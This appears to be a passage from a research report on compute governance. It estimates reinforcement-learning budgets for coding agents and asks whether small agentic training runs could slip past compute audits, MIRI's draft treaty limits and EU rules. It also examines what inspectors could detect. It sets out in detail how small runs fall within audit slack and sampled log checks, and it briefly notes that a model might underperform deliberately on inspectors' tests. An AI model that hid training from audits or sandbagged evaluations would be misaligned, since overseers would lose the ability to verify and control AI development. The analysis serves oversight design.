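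Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but advises caution about the factor of 10,000. The charts have few data points, and outsiders know little about the details behind them. Better algorithms can also make the curve steeper. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as much as GRPO for the same multiplication of compute. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at the time of o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the company's training costs.

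Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts implies a gain of about 16 points on AIME for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Independent log-linear fits by Cheng and colleagues imply similar gains on AIME 2024, with 13 points for their mathematics run and 22 for the run with programming problems. The models and their scales are very different, so the agreement may be partly luck. But 10 to 20 points per tenfold increase seems a fair rule of thumb for mathematics with methods like GRPO.

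The information argument alone can't explain the shape of this curve. If every GPU-hour delivered a millionth of the information, training would take a million times longer, but each further tenfold increase in GPU-hours would still add as much as before. The curve flattens only if the information per GPU-hour falls during training. That would happen if attempts got longer or success rates approached 100%.

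More inference compute can't always replace reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible, including many long software tasks, that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference compute.

### What leading developers spend

The best-documented large reinforcement learning run produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained mainly on mathematics and programming. According to Khatri and colleagues, the run took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak arithmetic rate. That is 22 times the compute of SA-SWE-32B's run and 100 to 240 times that of a run on Qwen3.5-9B. But it is only 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain its model.

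Compute budgets for reinforcement learning then grew quickly. Khatri and colleagues report a more than tenfold increase from o1 to o3, and a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video suggests that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pretraining.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models once used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. New methods for training reasoning then let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and match the result. OpenAI appears to have scaled up post-training on a smaller model, so GPT-5 probably took less total training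 compute than GPT-4.5.

Even the smallest amount in that example, $2 million, is much more than the runs on open models cost. At $2 per H100-hour, it would buy a million hours, more than 200 times as many as SA-SWE-32B took.

Later disclosures show post-training overtaking pretraining in compute, at least at companies that start from someone else's model. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek credits its model's performance partly to a larger post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says that 85% of the compute behind its Composer 2.5 agent went into further training and reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the other 15% is Kimi K2.5's own training, Cursor used almost six times as much compute as Moonshot.

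*Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), a secondhand account by the digital agency Digital Applied, reports that the earlier Composer 1.5 used more compute in post-training than in pretraining. It also reports that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained model.

| Model | What the figure covers | Compute relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Reinforcement learning | 3.75% |
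| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Reinforcement learning, read from a chart | about 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | All post-training | more than 10% |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | All post-training, secondhand | more than 100% |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | All training after Kimi K2.5 | about 570% |

The last row isn't purely reinforcement learning. For Composer 2, which started from the same Kimi K2.5, Cursor first continued pretraining on a code-heavy mix of data. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a model that predicts text better after this stage also does better after reinforcement learning. Cursor evidently doesn't consider later training a full substitute for a stronger base model. When it released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute.

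### Is the first part cheap, or are small runs just small?

These budgets could mean that small runs fall far short of leading agents, since companies wouldn't pay for 100,000 GPU-hours or more if 1,000 did nearly as well. They could instead mean that the first part of the gain takes little compute and the rest takes much more, so a small run captures a good share of what reinforcement learning offers on a given kind of task.

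Spending alone doesn't show how much reinforcement learning improves an agent. A leading agent also has a stronger starting model and better training data, and its developer trains it on many kinds of task at once. A company with millions of users may also be willing to pay a great deal for a few extra benchmark points. More useful comparisons keep the pretrained model fixed and vary the amount of reinforcement learning.

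*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. SWE-1.6 starts from the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5, with an improved recipe and infrastructure for about 100 times more compute. An early version scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, but it had also begun to overthink and check its own work too often. Training was still going on, and Cognition doesn't say how much of the extra compute this version had used. If it was close to 100 times more, 11% is a small gain. By comparison, SA-SWE-32B's whole run improved its starting model's score on an easier benchmark by 61% (from 24.4% to 39.4%).

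The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth for a single kind of task. The early rise in the mathematics runs, the log-linear fits and the size of the gains from small coding runs all support it. But the first reading is right about the final level. Longer answers and larger batches gave higher ceilings that only large runs could reach, and a recipe that suits a small run may never reach them. Nobody has yet published a curve for agents that covers 1,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so we don't know what share of the gain a small run captures.

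The gain from a small run also depends heavily on how much reinforcement learning the starting model has already had. If we extend the AIME 2024 fit from Cheng and colleagues far beyond its data, purely as an illustration, the first 5,000 GPU-hours add about 33 points, but 5,000 more add only about half a point to a model that has already had 100,000. That would explain why gains from small runs have shrunk as open models have improved. It would also mean that a small run helps most on tasks that the model's original developer neglected, because the model may still be near the bottom of the curve there.

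## Could such a run fit inside the uncertainty of a compute audit?

Such a run could easily fit inside the uncertainty of an audit that compares only total compute, if the developer is large. SA-SWE-32B's training run took about 0.007% as many chip-hours as a pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP, while the European Union accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30%. Even the run behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was 22 times larger, would fall well within that margin. An audit has a better chance of detecting agentic runs if it checks chips in small groups, or if the runs grow far larger than the published ones.

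### When a run disappears into a total

Suppose a developer declares D hours of computing, and an auditor can check that figure to within a fraction u. The auditor can't account for up to D × u hours, which is the *audit slack*. An extra run of R hours goes unnoticed if

R < D × u

Put the other way, the auditor notices the run only if u is smaller than R / D. (This treats u as a hard limit. If u is only a typical error, the run has to be about twice the slack before the auditor can be fairly sure that it isn't chance.)

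R and D have to be in the same unit. Developers of small runs mostly report GPU-hours, while laws and treaty proposals use FLOP. At 40% utilization, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours.

For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or 101,376 GPU-hours. An H800-hour counts as one H100-hour here. DeepSeek also published a total for its starting model, DeepSeek-V3, whose full training took 2.788 million H800-hours. (*DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests AI research agents, quotes this figure to correct a statement that had inflated it a thousandfold.)

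The table gives each run's compute as a percentage of each of four totals. An audit of a total could detect the run only if the audit's error were no larger than that percentage.

| Run | H100-hours (R) | 10^26 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (D), in H100-hours | | 70 million | 2.8 million | 700,000 | 7,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Zhang and colleagues | 420–1,000 | 0.0006–0.0014% | 0.015–0.036% | 0.06–0.14% | 6–14% |
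| SA-SWE-32B, Cao and colleagues | 4,601 | 0.007% | 0.17% | 0.66% | 66% |
| DeepSWE, Together AI | 9,180 | 0.013% | 0.33% | 1.3% | 131% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,376 | 0.14% | 3.6% | 14% | 1,440% |

If the 10^26 FLOP run lasted 90 days, SA-SWE-32B's whole training would equal less than nine minutes of its compute, and R1-Zero's about three hours.

These shares depend on the unit. By the recipe count, which multiplies tokens by parameters, SA-SWE-32B's run used 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.055% of 10^24 FLOP. That is a twelfth of its share in chip-hours, because the chips did so little of the counted arithmetic per hour. An audit of chip time is therefore about twelve times as sensitive to a run like this as an audit of FLOP with the same percentage error.

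### How accurate is compute accounting?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the error in a real compute audit. The nearest thing is the 30% tolerance in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which applies to developers' own estimates. The Commission chose this margin partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training ends. An inspector with full access to the chips and logs should be more accurate, but nobody has shown by how much.

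The next table gives the runs that an audit would notice at various levels of error.

| Audit error (u) | Total of 10^26 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3's total | Total of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | None | R1-Zero |
| 1% | None | R1-Zero | R1-Zero, DeepSWE |
| 0.1% | R1-Zero | R1-Zero, DeepSWE, SA-SWE-32B | All, including the longest Qwen3.5-9B runs |

A 30% margin of error on a total of 10^26 FLOP is 21 million H100-hours, enough for about 4,600 runs the size of SA-SWE-32B's. An audit would have to be accurate to one part in 15,000 to detect one such run.

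An auditor converting chip time to FLOP can easily be off by tens of percent. DeepSeek-V3's training used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Given its chip-hours, that implies an average utilization of about 30%. An auditor who knew the exact chip-hours but assumed 40% would overestimate the total by a third, or about 10^24 FLOP. That error is about 1,800 times the FLOP count from SA-SWE-32B's recipe.

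Counting chip-hours avoids this problem, but published figures are still imprecise. For the training of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* gives "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours". Four days is 96 hours, and on 512 chips the difference is 8,192 GPU-hours, nearly twice SA-SWE-32B's entire run. Such rounding is ordinary in a research paper, and the company's own logs are surely more precise, but an audit that relied on published statements would include this imprecision.

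Independent errors partly cancel when an auditor adds up many jobs. If a developer declares 1,000 jobs of equal size, each with an independent error of about 30%, the error in the total is 30% divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 1%. Errors that all the jobs share, such as those from a wrong assumption about utilization, don't cancel, because they shift every estimate in the same direction.

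A larger problem is that declared training compute doesn't cover everything the chips did. The European Commission lets developers leave out compute used for model evaluations, for exploratory research that only teaches the staff something, and for failed experiments in generating data, which is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how capable a model is. Epoch AI's estimates for three companies put final training runs at only 10% to 23% of spending on research and development compute. An auditor who subtracted those runs from the chips' capacity would be left with most of the chip time, nearly all of it legitimate. To use the condition above, D has to cover every job, including experiments and the running of finished models. For a large developer, that makes D several times bigger than any single training run.

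### Checking smaller pieces

An auditor can choose a smaller D. Suppose inspectors check the chips in groups of 16 and compare the chip time each group used in each two-week period with the time its declared jobs should have taken. Each comparison then covers 5,376 H100-hours, and SA-SWE-32B's run would be 86% of that, well above an error of 30%.

A fine-grained audit can raise false alarms because it checks so many accounts. Seventy million H100-hours divide into about 13,000 accounts. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30%, about 28 accounts would show an excess that large by chance, and the inspectors would have to look into all of them to find the real one. With a standard deviation of 10%, there would be practically no false alarms. A fine-grained audit therefore needs moderate accuracy in every account, which is far easier to achieve than an accuracy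 of one part in 15,000 overall.

Inspectors could find out how long a job should take by running it again. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects this and other methods, such as on-site inspectors and measurements of power and network traffic, from eight proposals for international AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring doesn't become weaker just because a violation needs less computing, as long as inspectors monitor each chip individually. It does become more expensive, because more actors have enough chips to break the rule.

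Their argument applies only to chips that inspectors already know about. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but they still expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for. The SA-SWE-32B run needed 16 chips and the R1-Zero run needed 512, so a worldwide count of chips can't rule out runs of either size.

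### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

A legal limit on training requires a different measurement, the size of a single run. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* set a limit in FLOP, and MIRI's is the lowest and the only one with a number for post-training.

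- *Above 10^24 FLOP*, the draft forbids any training run.
- *Above 10^23 FLOP*, it forbids post-training. This includes all further training of models that existed before the agreement.
- *Between 10^22 FLOP and those limits*, a developer must report the run in advance, let inspectors review the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- *Below 10^22 FLOP*, a run needs no approval.

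Separately, any group of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

Article II of the draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, and it names reinforcement learning as an example. For FLOP, it takes the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. That settles how to treat different number formats. It doesn't settle whether to count text generation, or the repeated reading of a transcript after every tool call. The choice can move a small agentic run across the 10^22 line:

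| Way of counting SA-SWE-32B's run | FLOP | Relative to the 10^22 line |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe count | 5.5 × 10^20 | 5.5% |
| Recipe count with repeated reading (rough estimate) | 2.2 × 10^21 | 22% |
| Chip time at 40% utilization | 6.6 × 10^21 | 66% |
| Chip time at peak rate | 1.6 × 10^22 | 164% |

The drafters use the last method in their arithmetic. They write that 10^22 FLOP would take 16 H100s around one week, which is true only if the chips run at their full peak rate. At 40% utilization, it would take 18 days. SA-SWE-32B's run took about twelve days on 16 H100s, so it exceeds the 10^22 FLOP threshold by the drafters' arithmetic but stays under it at any realistic utilization.

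The same ambiguity affects R1-Zero at the higher limit. Its chips could have done 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at their peak rate. The draft would forbid the run if average utilization was above 28%, and would only require approval if it was somewhat lower. The draft leaves many details to annexes, and one of them could specify how to count FLOP.

The cluster rule and the FLOP rule can also apply to different runs. Cao and colleagues used 16 H100s, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored. The much smaller runs on Qwen3.5-9B used a server with eight newer AMD chips, which together have the capacity of about 20 H100s. That server would have to be in a monitored facility, even though the runs are below 10^22 FLOP by every method of counting.

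### Why the limits are where they are

In a post about the thresholds, the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains that it would rather limit what a model can do. But a developer can only test that after training, when it may be too late, so the team uses a limit in FLOP, which applies before training starts. Nobody knows how much training superintelligence would take, and existing models seem close to some dangerous abilities. The team compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It therefore put the main limit, 10^24 FLOP, a little below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1. It also wanted a margin for better algorithms, since it expects an agreement would take a year or two to come into force.

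The lower limits were set for more practical reasons. The 10^22 limit is high enough that hobbyists won't exceed it by accident. The limit on post-training exists because governments can't recall models once anyone can download them, but might still prevent large modifications to them. Ease of monitoring had little influence on the limits, and the team concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

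MIRI's draft permits a small agentic run below 10^22 FLOP, on the assumption that so little training can't produce anything close to superintelligence, so inspectors who miss such a run haven't missed a violation. A rule that allowed AI tools but forbade general agents couldn't rely on that assumption. It would need limits well below 10^22 FLOP, in the range where audits are weakest.

One reader of the post objected that a plan shouldn't depend on catching very small runs. The reader thinks that 10^20 FLOP, or 27 H100-hours at peak rate, might be enough to build superintelligence, but that enforcing a limit that low would be very impractical.

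The 27-hour figure is speculation, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because SA-SWE-32B's run took 170 times as long and would still be too small to notice in most compute totals. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, accepts much of this point in *The Closing Window* (2026). He writes that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold aren't dangerous. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The objection is weaker against monitoring of individual chips, which doesn't rely on a run being large, but such monitoring covers only the chips in declared facilities.

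### How the law treats a modified model

Current law mostly doesn't cover modifications of this size. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become the legal provider of a new model, with duties such as documentation. The European Commission considers this likely when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the Act classes the original model as posing systemic risk.

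SA-SWE-32B's run would fall below even the lowest of these lines, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because its chips could have done at most half that much at their peak rate. R1-Zero used 3.6% of DeepSeek-V3's training hours, so it would also be far below a third. Cursor's later training of Kimi K2.5 used almost six times the original compute, so it would be well above a third.

The one-third threshold is a guide; the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. In principle, a small run with a large effect could count. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the threshold applies only to outside companies. Further training by the original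 developer is part of the same model's life cycle, however much compute it uses.

How much of an agentic run's compute counts also depends on whether the model has systemic risk. For models without it, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. Read narrowly, this excludes the compute used to generate rollouts, which can be nearly nine tenths of the run's arithmetic. For models with systemic risk, developers should generally count all compute that adds to the model's capabilities, including what they use to generate private training data that they later discard.

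American proposals set similarly high thresholds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the fine-tuning of a very large model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommended that the United States count fine-tuning towards its reporting threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They had found that fine-tuning with 14.4% of that compute raised a model's performance by about 2%, a statistically significant amount. That evidence came from older kinds of fine-tuning and carries over poorly, as the small agentic runs show. A 15% threshold would miss R1-Zero and every small coding run.

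Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a two-level threshold. It would cover all models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, as well as models above a lower line, such as 10^24, if later training had taught them to make good use of long reasoning. He suggests this because extra inference compute can substitute for pretraining. By his rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model with 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform about as well as one with 10^27.

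Ord worries that this would add complexity and make the threshold less clear. It would also be hard to check with a compute audit, because whether the lower threshold applied would depend on the kind of post-training a model had, however little compute that took. For a model with 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, a run like SA-SWE-32B's could determine its legal status while adding 0.7% to its chip-hours. A regulator would do better to test whether the model improves with longer reasoning.

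### If agentic runs become much larger

All these comparisons use runs on fairly small models and short tasks. Agents that work for days might need far more training, which would increase R. Recent runs already allow longer rollouts. *SWE-Universe* (2026) trained a coding agent with up to 200 turns and 128K tokens per rollout, four times the limits for SA-SWE-32B. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, improved from about 32% to 42.0% on a test of software repair in several programming languages.

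We can scale up SA-SWE-32B's run to see when an audit would start to notice it. Suppose a developer uses the same 125 steps and 64 tasks per step, but a model with 100 billion parameters in use for each token instead of 33 billion. Suppose also that the tasks are long enough to need a million tokens per rollout, and that success is rare enough to need 64 attempts per task instead of 8. If chip time grows in proportion to the recipe count, the run grows like this:

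| Change, added to the ones above it | Factor | H100-hours | Share of 10^26 FLOP | Share of DeepSeek-V3's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-SWE-32B as published | — | 4,601 | 0.007% | 0.17% |
| 100 billion parameters in use | 3 | 14,000 | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| One million tokens per rollout | 31 | 425,000 | 0.6% | 15% |
| 64 attempts per task | 8 | 3.4 million | 4.8% | 122% |

The last run takes more compute than all of DeepSeek-V3's training. Any reasonable audit of a developer that size would detect it, even with an error of 30%. If the developer's total were 10^26 FLOP, the audit would need an error below about 5%, which seems far more achievable than one part in 15,000. Failed runs, such as those in the development of DeepSWE, would add to the total.

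The estimate could be too high or too low. The chips that trained SA-SWE-32B ran at only 3.4% of their peak arithmetic rate by the recipe count. If the scaled-up run reached 40%, the version with 8 attempts per task would take about 36,000 H100-hours instead of 425,000. But the recipe count leaves out attention, which takes a lot of compute on long texts. If the larger model had attention layers of the same shape as Qwen3-32B's, including them would raise the 8-attempt version from 5 × 10^22 to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above MIRI's limit for post-training. Newer designs that use less compute for attention would lower this figure.

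The size of such a run also affects where it can take place. A run of 425,000 H100-hours would take three years on 16 H100s. Finishing in 18 days would take about 1,000 H100s, which MIRI's draft would require to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors could then check the chips individually, so the uncertainty in the developer's total would matter much less.

Better methods bring R back down. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The 425,000-hour run would shrink to the size of SA-SWE-32B's in about four years at the slowest rate and about 13 months at the fastest. These estimates cover AI training in general, so agentic reinforcement learning may improve faster or slower.

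## What else would a small agentic run leave for an inspector to find?

An inspector with access to a developer's machines, files and staff could find good evidence of a small agentic run, even if the run used too little compute to stand out in the developer's total. The most useful sources would be the training tasks, the logs and the people who did the work. Comparing the model's weights from before and after the run would show that someone had changed the model, but probably not why. None of this helps if inspectors don't know about the site, and a run on 8 or 16 chips needs only a small site.

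### Sandboxes, tasks and grading code

Each rollout in progress needs its own *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the software the agent works on. In the coding runs by Wu and colleagues, a training step could need 512 sandboxes at once, for 8 attempts at each of 64 tasks. Two machines without AI chips, each with 128 processor cores and about 500 gigabytes of memory, were enough to run them all. Each sandbox reserved only 8% of a core and 300 megabytes of memory.

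The logs from a small run might attract an inspector's attention, even though its two ordinary servers wouldn't. A run of 270 steps creates about 138,000 sandboxes, in groups of eight for the same task, whereas testing a model three times on SWE-bench Verified creates only 1,500.

Some other work looks much more like training. Golubev and colleagues, for example, had their model attempt thousands of tasks ten times each just to produce transcripts for imitation. A developer of a narrow tool, such as a booking assistant, might also use the same algorithm and kind of sandbox as a developer of a general agent.

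To tell these apart, inspectors would have to read the tasks and the grading code. The grading code determines which behavior earns a reward, so it is the most direct evidence of what a run was for. But having the files is weak evidence of training, because anyone can download many of these task collections and use them for testing. Inspectors would also need records that connect the scores to changes in the weights.

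The sandboxes may be outside the facility that inspectors monitor. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues calls for countries to avoid keeping AI chips together with most other computers, which makes the chips easier to monitor but could put the sandboxes in a different building.

### What changed weights reveal

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called *checkpoints*, during training. An inspector with checkpoints from before and after a suspected run can compare them number by number.

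*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only about 5% to 30% of their parameters had visibly changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 14% had changed after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, later found a wider range using a stricter test of whether a stored number had changed. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised training.

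Rounding explains much of this. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). Reinforcement learning becomes unstable at high learning rates, so they use low ones, and most of the resulting changes are too small to store. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that about 99% of the 16-bit weights can stay the same between updates even when nearly all the weights in the high-precision copy have changed.

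Inspectors can detect a change by comparing weight files, even if training altered only a small share of the weights. If 5% of the weights in a 33-billion-parameter model change, 1.65 billion numbers differ, and a single difference would show that the files aren't identical. It is harder to make sure that the developer really uses those files. If the developer trained an adapter, the original weights would be unchanged, so inspectors have to examine everything that runs together with the model.

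Sparse changes don't prove that a developer used reinforcement learning, either. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) points to similar patterns in supervised training on text close to what the model would write itself, and in on-policy distillation, where a model learns from a teacher's predictions on the model's own attempts.

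### Do the weights reveal a run's purpose?

Which weights change seems to depend more on the starting model than on the task. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different developers trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using mathematics, programming or a mixture of subjects. In the layer they examined most closely, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two models changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance.

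Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng offer a mathematical reason. For each weight i, they show that

|g_i| ≤ S × √F_i

where g_i is the average push that training gives the weight in one step. F_i, the *Fisher* value, measures how sensitive the model's own outputs are to that weight. S depends on the rewards but is the same for every weight. A weight with a tiny F_i therefore gets only a small push, whatever the task, as long as S isn't very large.

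They tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. Before training, they picked the 0.1% of weights with the highest F_i and froze the rest. The model still made 85% of the improvement it made when all its weights could change. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the rewards still affect which of the sensitive weights move and in which direction.

The direction of the changes might therefore be better evidence of a run's purpose than their location. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the changes in two models trained with reinforcement learning and found them nearly at right angles in every layer, so they had almost no direction in common. This makes a universal fingerprint of reinforcement learning unlikely. It is still unknown whether two runs with the same purpose resemble each other enough for an inspector to recognize that purpose.

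### Testing the model before and after

An inspector can also give both versions of the model the same kind of long task and compare their scores. The number of tasks needed depends mostly on the size of the gain. If the true success rates are p₁ before training and p₂ after it, each version needs about

n = (z_a + z_b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

separate tasks. Here z_a depends on how many false alarms the inspector accepts, and z_b on how often the test should detect a real gain. The usual choice in research is a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, which gives z_a = 1.96 and z_b = 0.84. An inspector who tests hundreds of models would want something stricter, such as 0.1% and 95%.

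| Score before training | 5-point gain, usual standard | 15-point gain, usual standard | 5-point gain, strict standard | 15-point gain, strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 tasks | 70 tasks | 1,340 tasks | 220 tasks |
| 25% | 1,250 tasks | 150 tasks | 3,870 tasks | 460 tasks |
| 50% | 1,560 tasks | 170 tasks | 4,850 tasks | 520 tasks |

Using the same tasks for both versions would roughly halve these numbers, judging by the noise Bjarnason and colleagues measured between repeated runs, but the result would then apply only to those tasks.

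A gain of 15 points, like SA-SWE-32B's, is easy to detect with existing tests. A gain of 5 points, about what Qwen3.5-9B achieved with audited tasks, is much harder to detect. Wu and colleagues used test sets of 500, 300 and 89 tasks. With one attempt per task and a starting score of 25%, these would reliably detect gains of at least about 8, 10 and 20 points, respectively.

Testing on short tasks is quick. Attempts in one of the evaluations by Wu and colleagues took 19 minutes on average, so 2,500 of them would take under two hours with 512 sandboxes. But in the machine-learning competitions that the Agents-A1 Team used, one attempt can take 12 hours on a GPU. Detecting a 15-point gain from a baseline of 25% would take 300 attempts, or up to 3,600 GPU-hours, and detecting a 5-point gain would take up to 30,000 GPU-hours. SA-SWE-32B's entire training run took 4,601 GPU-hours, so detecting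 a run this way could take more computing than the run itself.

The inspector also has to pick the right tasks. SA-SWE-32B gained 15 points on software repair but only about 1.3 on the other tests. Reliably detecting a gain that small would take roughly 13,000 tasks per version. Even if a test finds a gain, it doesn't show what caused it, because imitation or a better scaffold can have the same effect. The inspector would need to know the cause to enforce a rule against a particular kind of training, but not to enforce a rule about what models can do.

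All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a developer could make the model underperform on purpose, or the model could do so itself. They think it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems.

### Checking the records

A developer can keep a register of everything its chips did for inspectors to check, which Scher and Thiergart call *compute accounting*. Inspectors try to verify enough of the register that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. To rule out a small agentic run, they would have to leave very few chip-hours unverified.

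Inspectors can check an entry by rerunning the job and comparing the result with the declared one. An agent's rollouts rarely repeat exactly, but if the developer saved the transcripts and scores, inspectors should be able to repeat just the weight update, which doesn't require the model to act again.

Inspectors would probably repeat only a sample of the jobs. Suppose the register has one entry per day and they check 5% of the entries at random. A falsely described run that lasted twelve days, as long as SA-SWE-32B's, would have a 46% chance of having at least one entry checked. A two-day run, as long as the longest ones on Qwen3.5-9B, would have about a 10% chance.

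International inspectors who repeat a job could also expose trade or military secrets. Scher and Thiergart say they would need a data center that every party trusts not to leak, which the two consider hard to achieve. A national regulator inspecting companies in its own country might find this easier.

### Inspectors on site

Inspectors can count chips, watch them with tamper-proof cameras, and measure their power use and network traffic. Such close supervision has precedents. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant.

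Outside measurements may not reveal an agentic run. Most of the computing in such a run can go into generating text, as it did in *Divergent Paths*, and chips do the same kind of work when they serve ordinary users. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could classify a chip's work from power measurements alone if a government were trying to mislead them. They think temporary access to the code could make this feasible.

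They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which is enough for serving text but not for joining a large training run. SA-SWE-32B's run needed only 16 chips, so it would fit inside one group. Their report concentrates on pretraining, and they say later training may need its own rules.

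If the checks don't give enough assurance, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires the operator to switch the chips off. That would work, but nobody could then use them.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People involved in a run can explain its purpose, which is hard to infer from weights or power use. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programs as highly feasible and think both could be ready within a year, while most of the technical methods they review need years of development.

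Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers would get secure reporting channels, protection from retaliation and asylum for themselves and their families.

Small runs are less likely to be reported because fewer people know about them. The paper by Wu and colleagues, for example, has five authors. If each person who knew about a forbidden run had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, a team of five would produce at least one report 23% of the time, and a project of 100 people more than 99% of the time. The 5% is only an illustration, but at any realistic figure, a large project would be more likely to be detected than a small one.

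Inspectors also can't interview everyone who might be able to do a small agentic run. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Advancing the frontier may require one of those researchers, but repeating a published recipe on an open model requires much less expertise.

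A credible report could lead to a *challenge inspection*, in which the host country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 per country each year. Each needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

### Known sites and hidden ones

Every method so far depends on inspectors having access. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: controlling chips at known sites, bringing new chips under control, and finding chips at hidden sites. They conclude that only the third becomes intractable as violations require less computing.

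Koopmanschap and Barten reason mostly from what a data center looks like from outside. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size, so satellites can usually detect it. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the facility fits in a 12-meter container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power. Deliberate concealment makes the search harder, and they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

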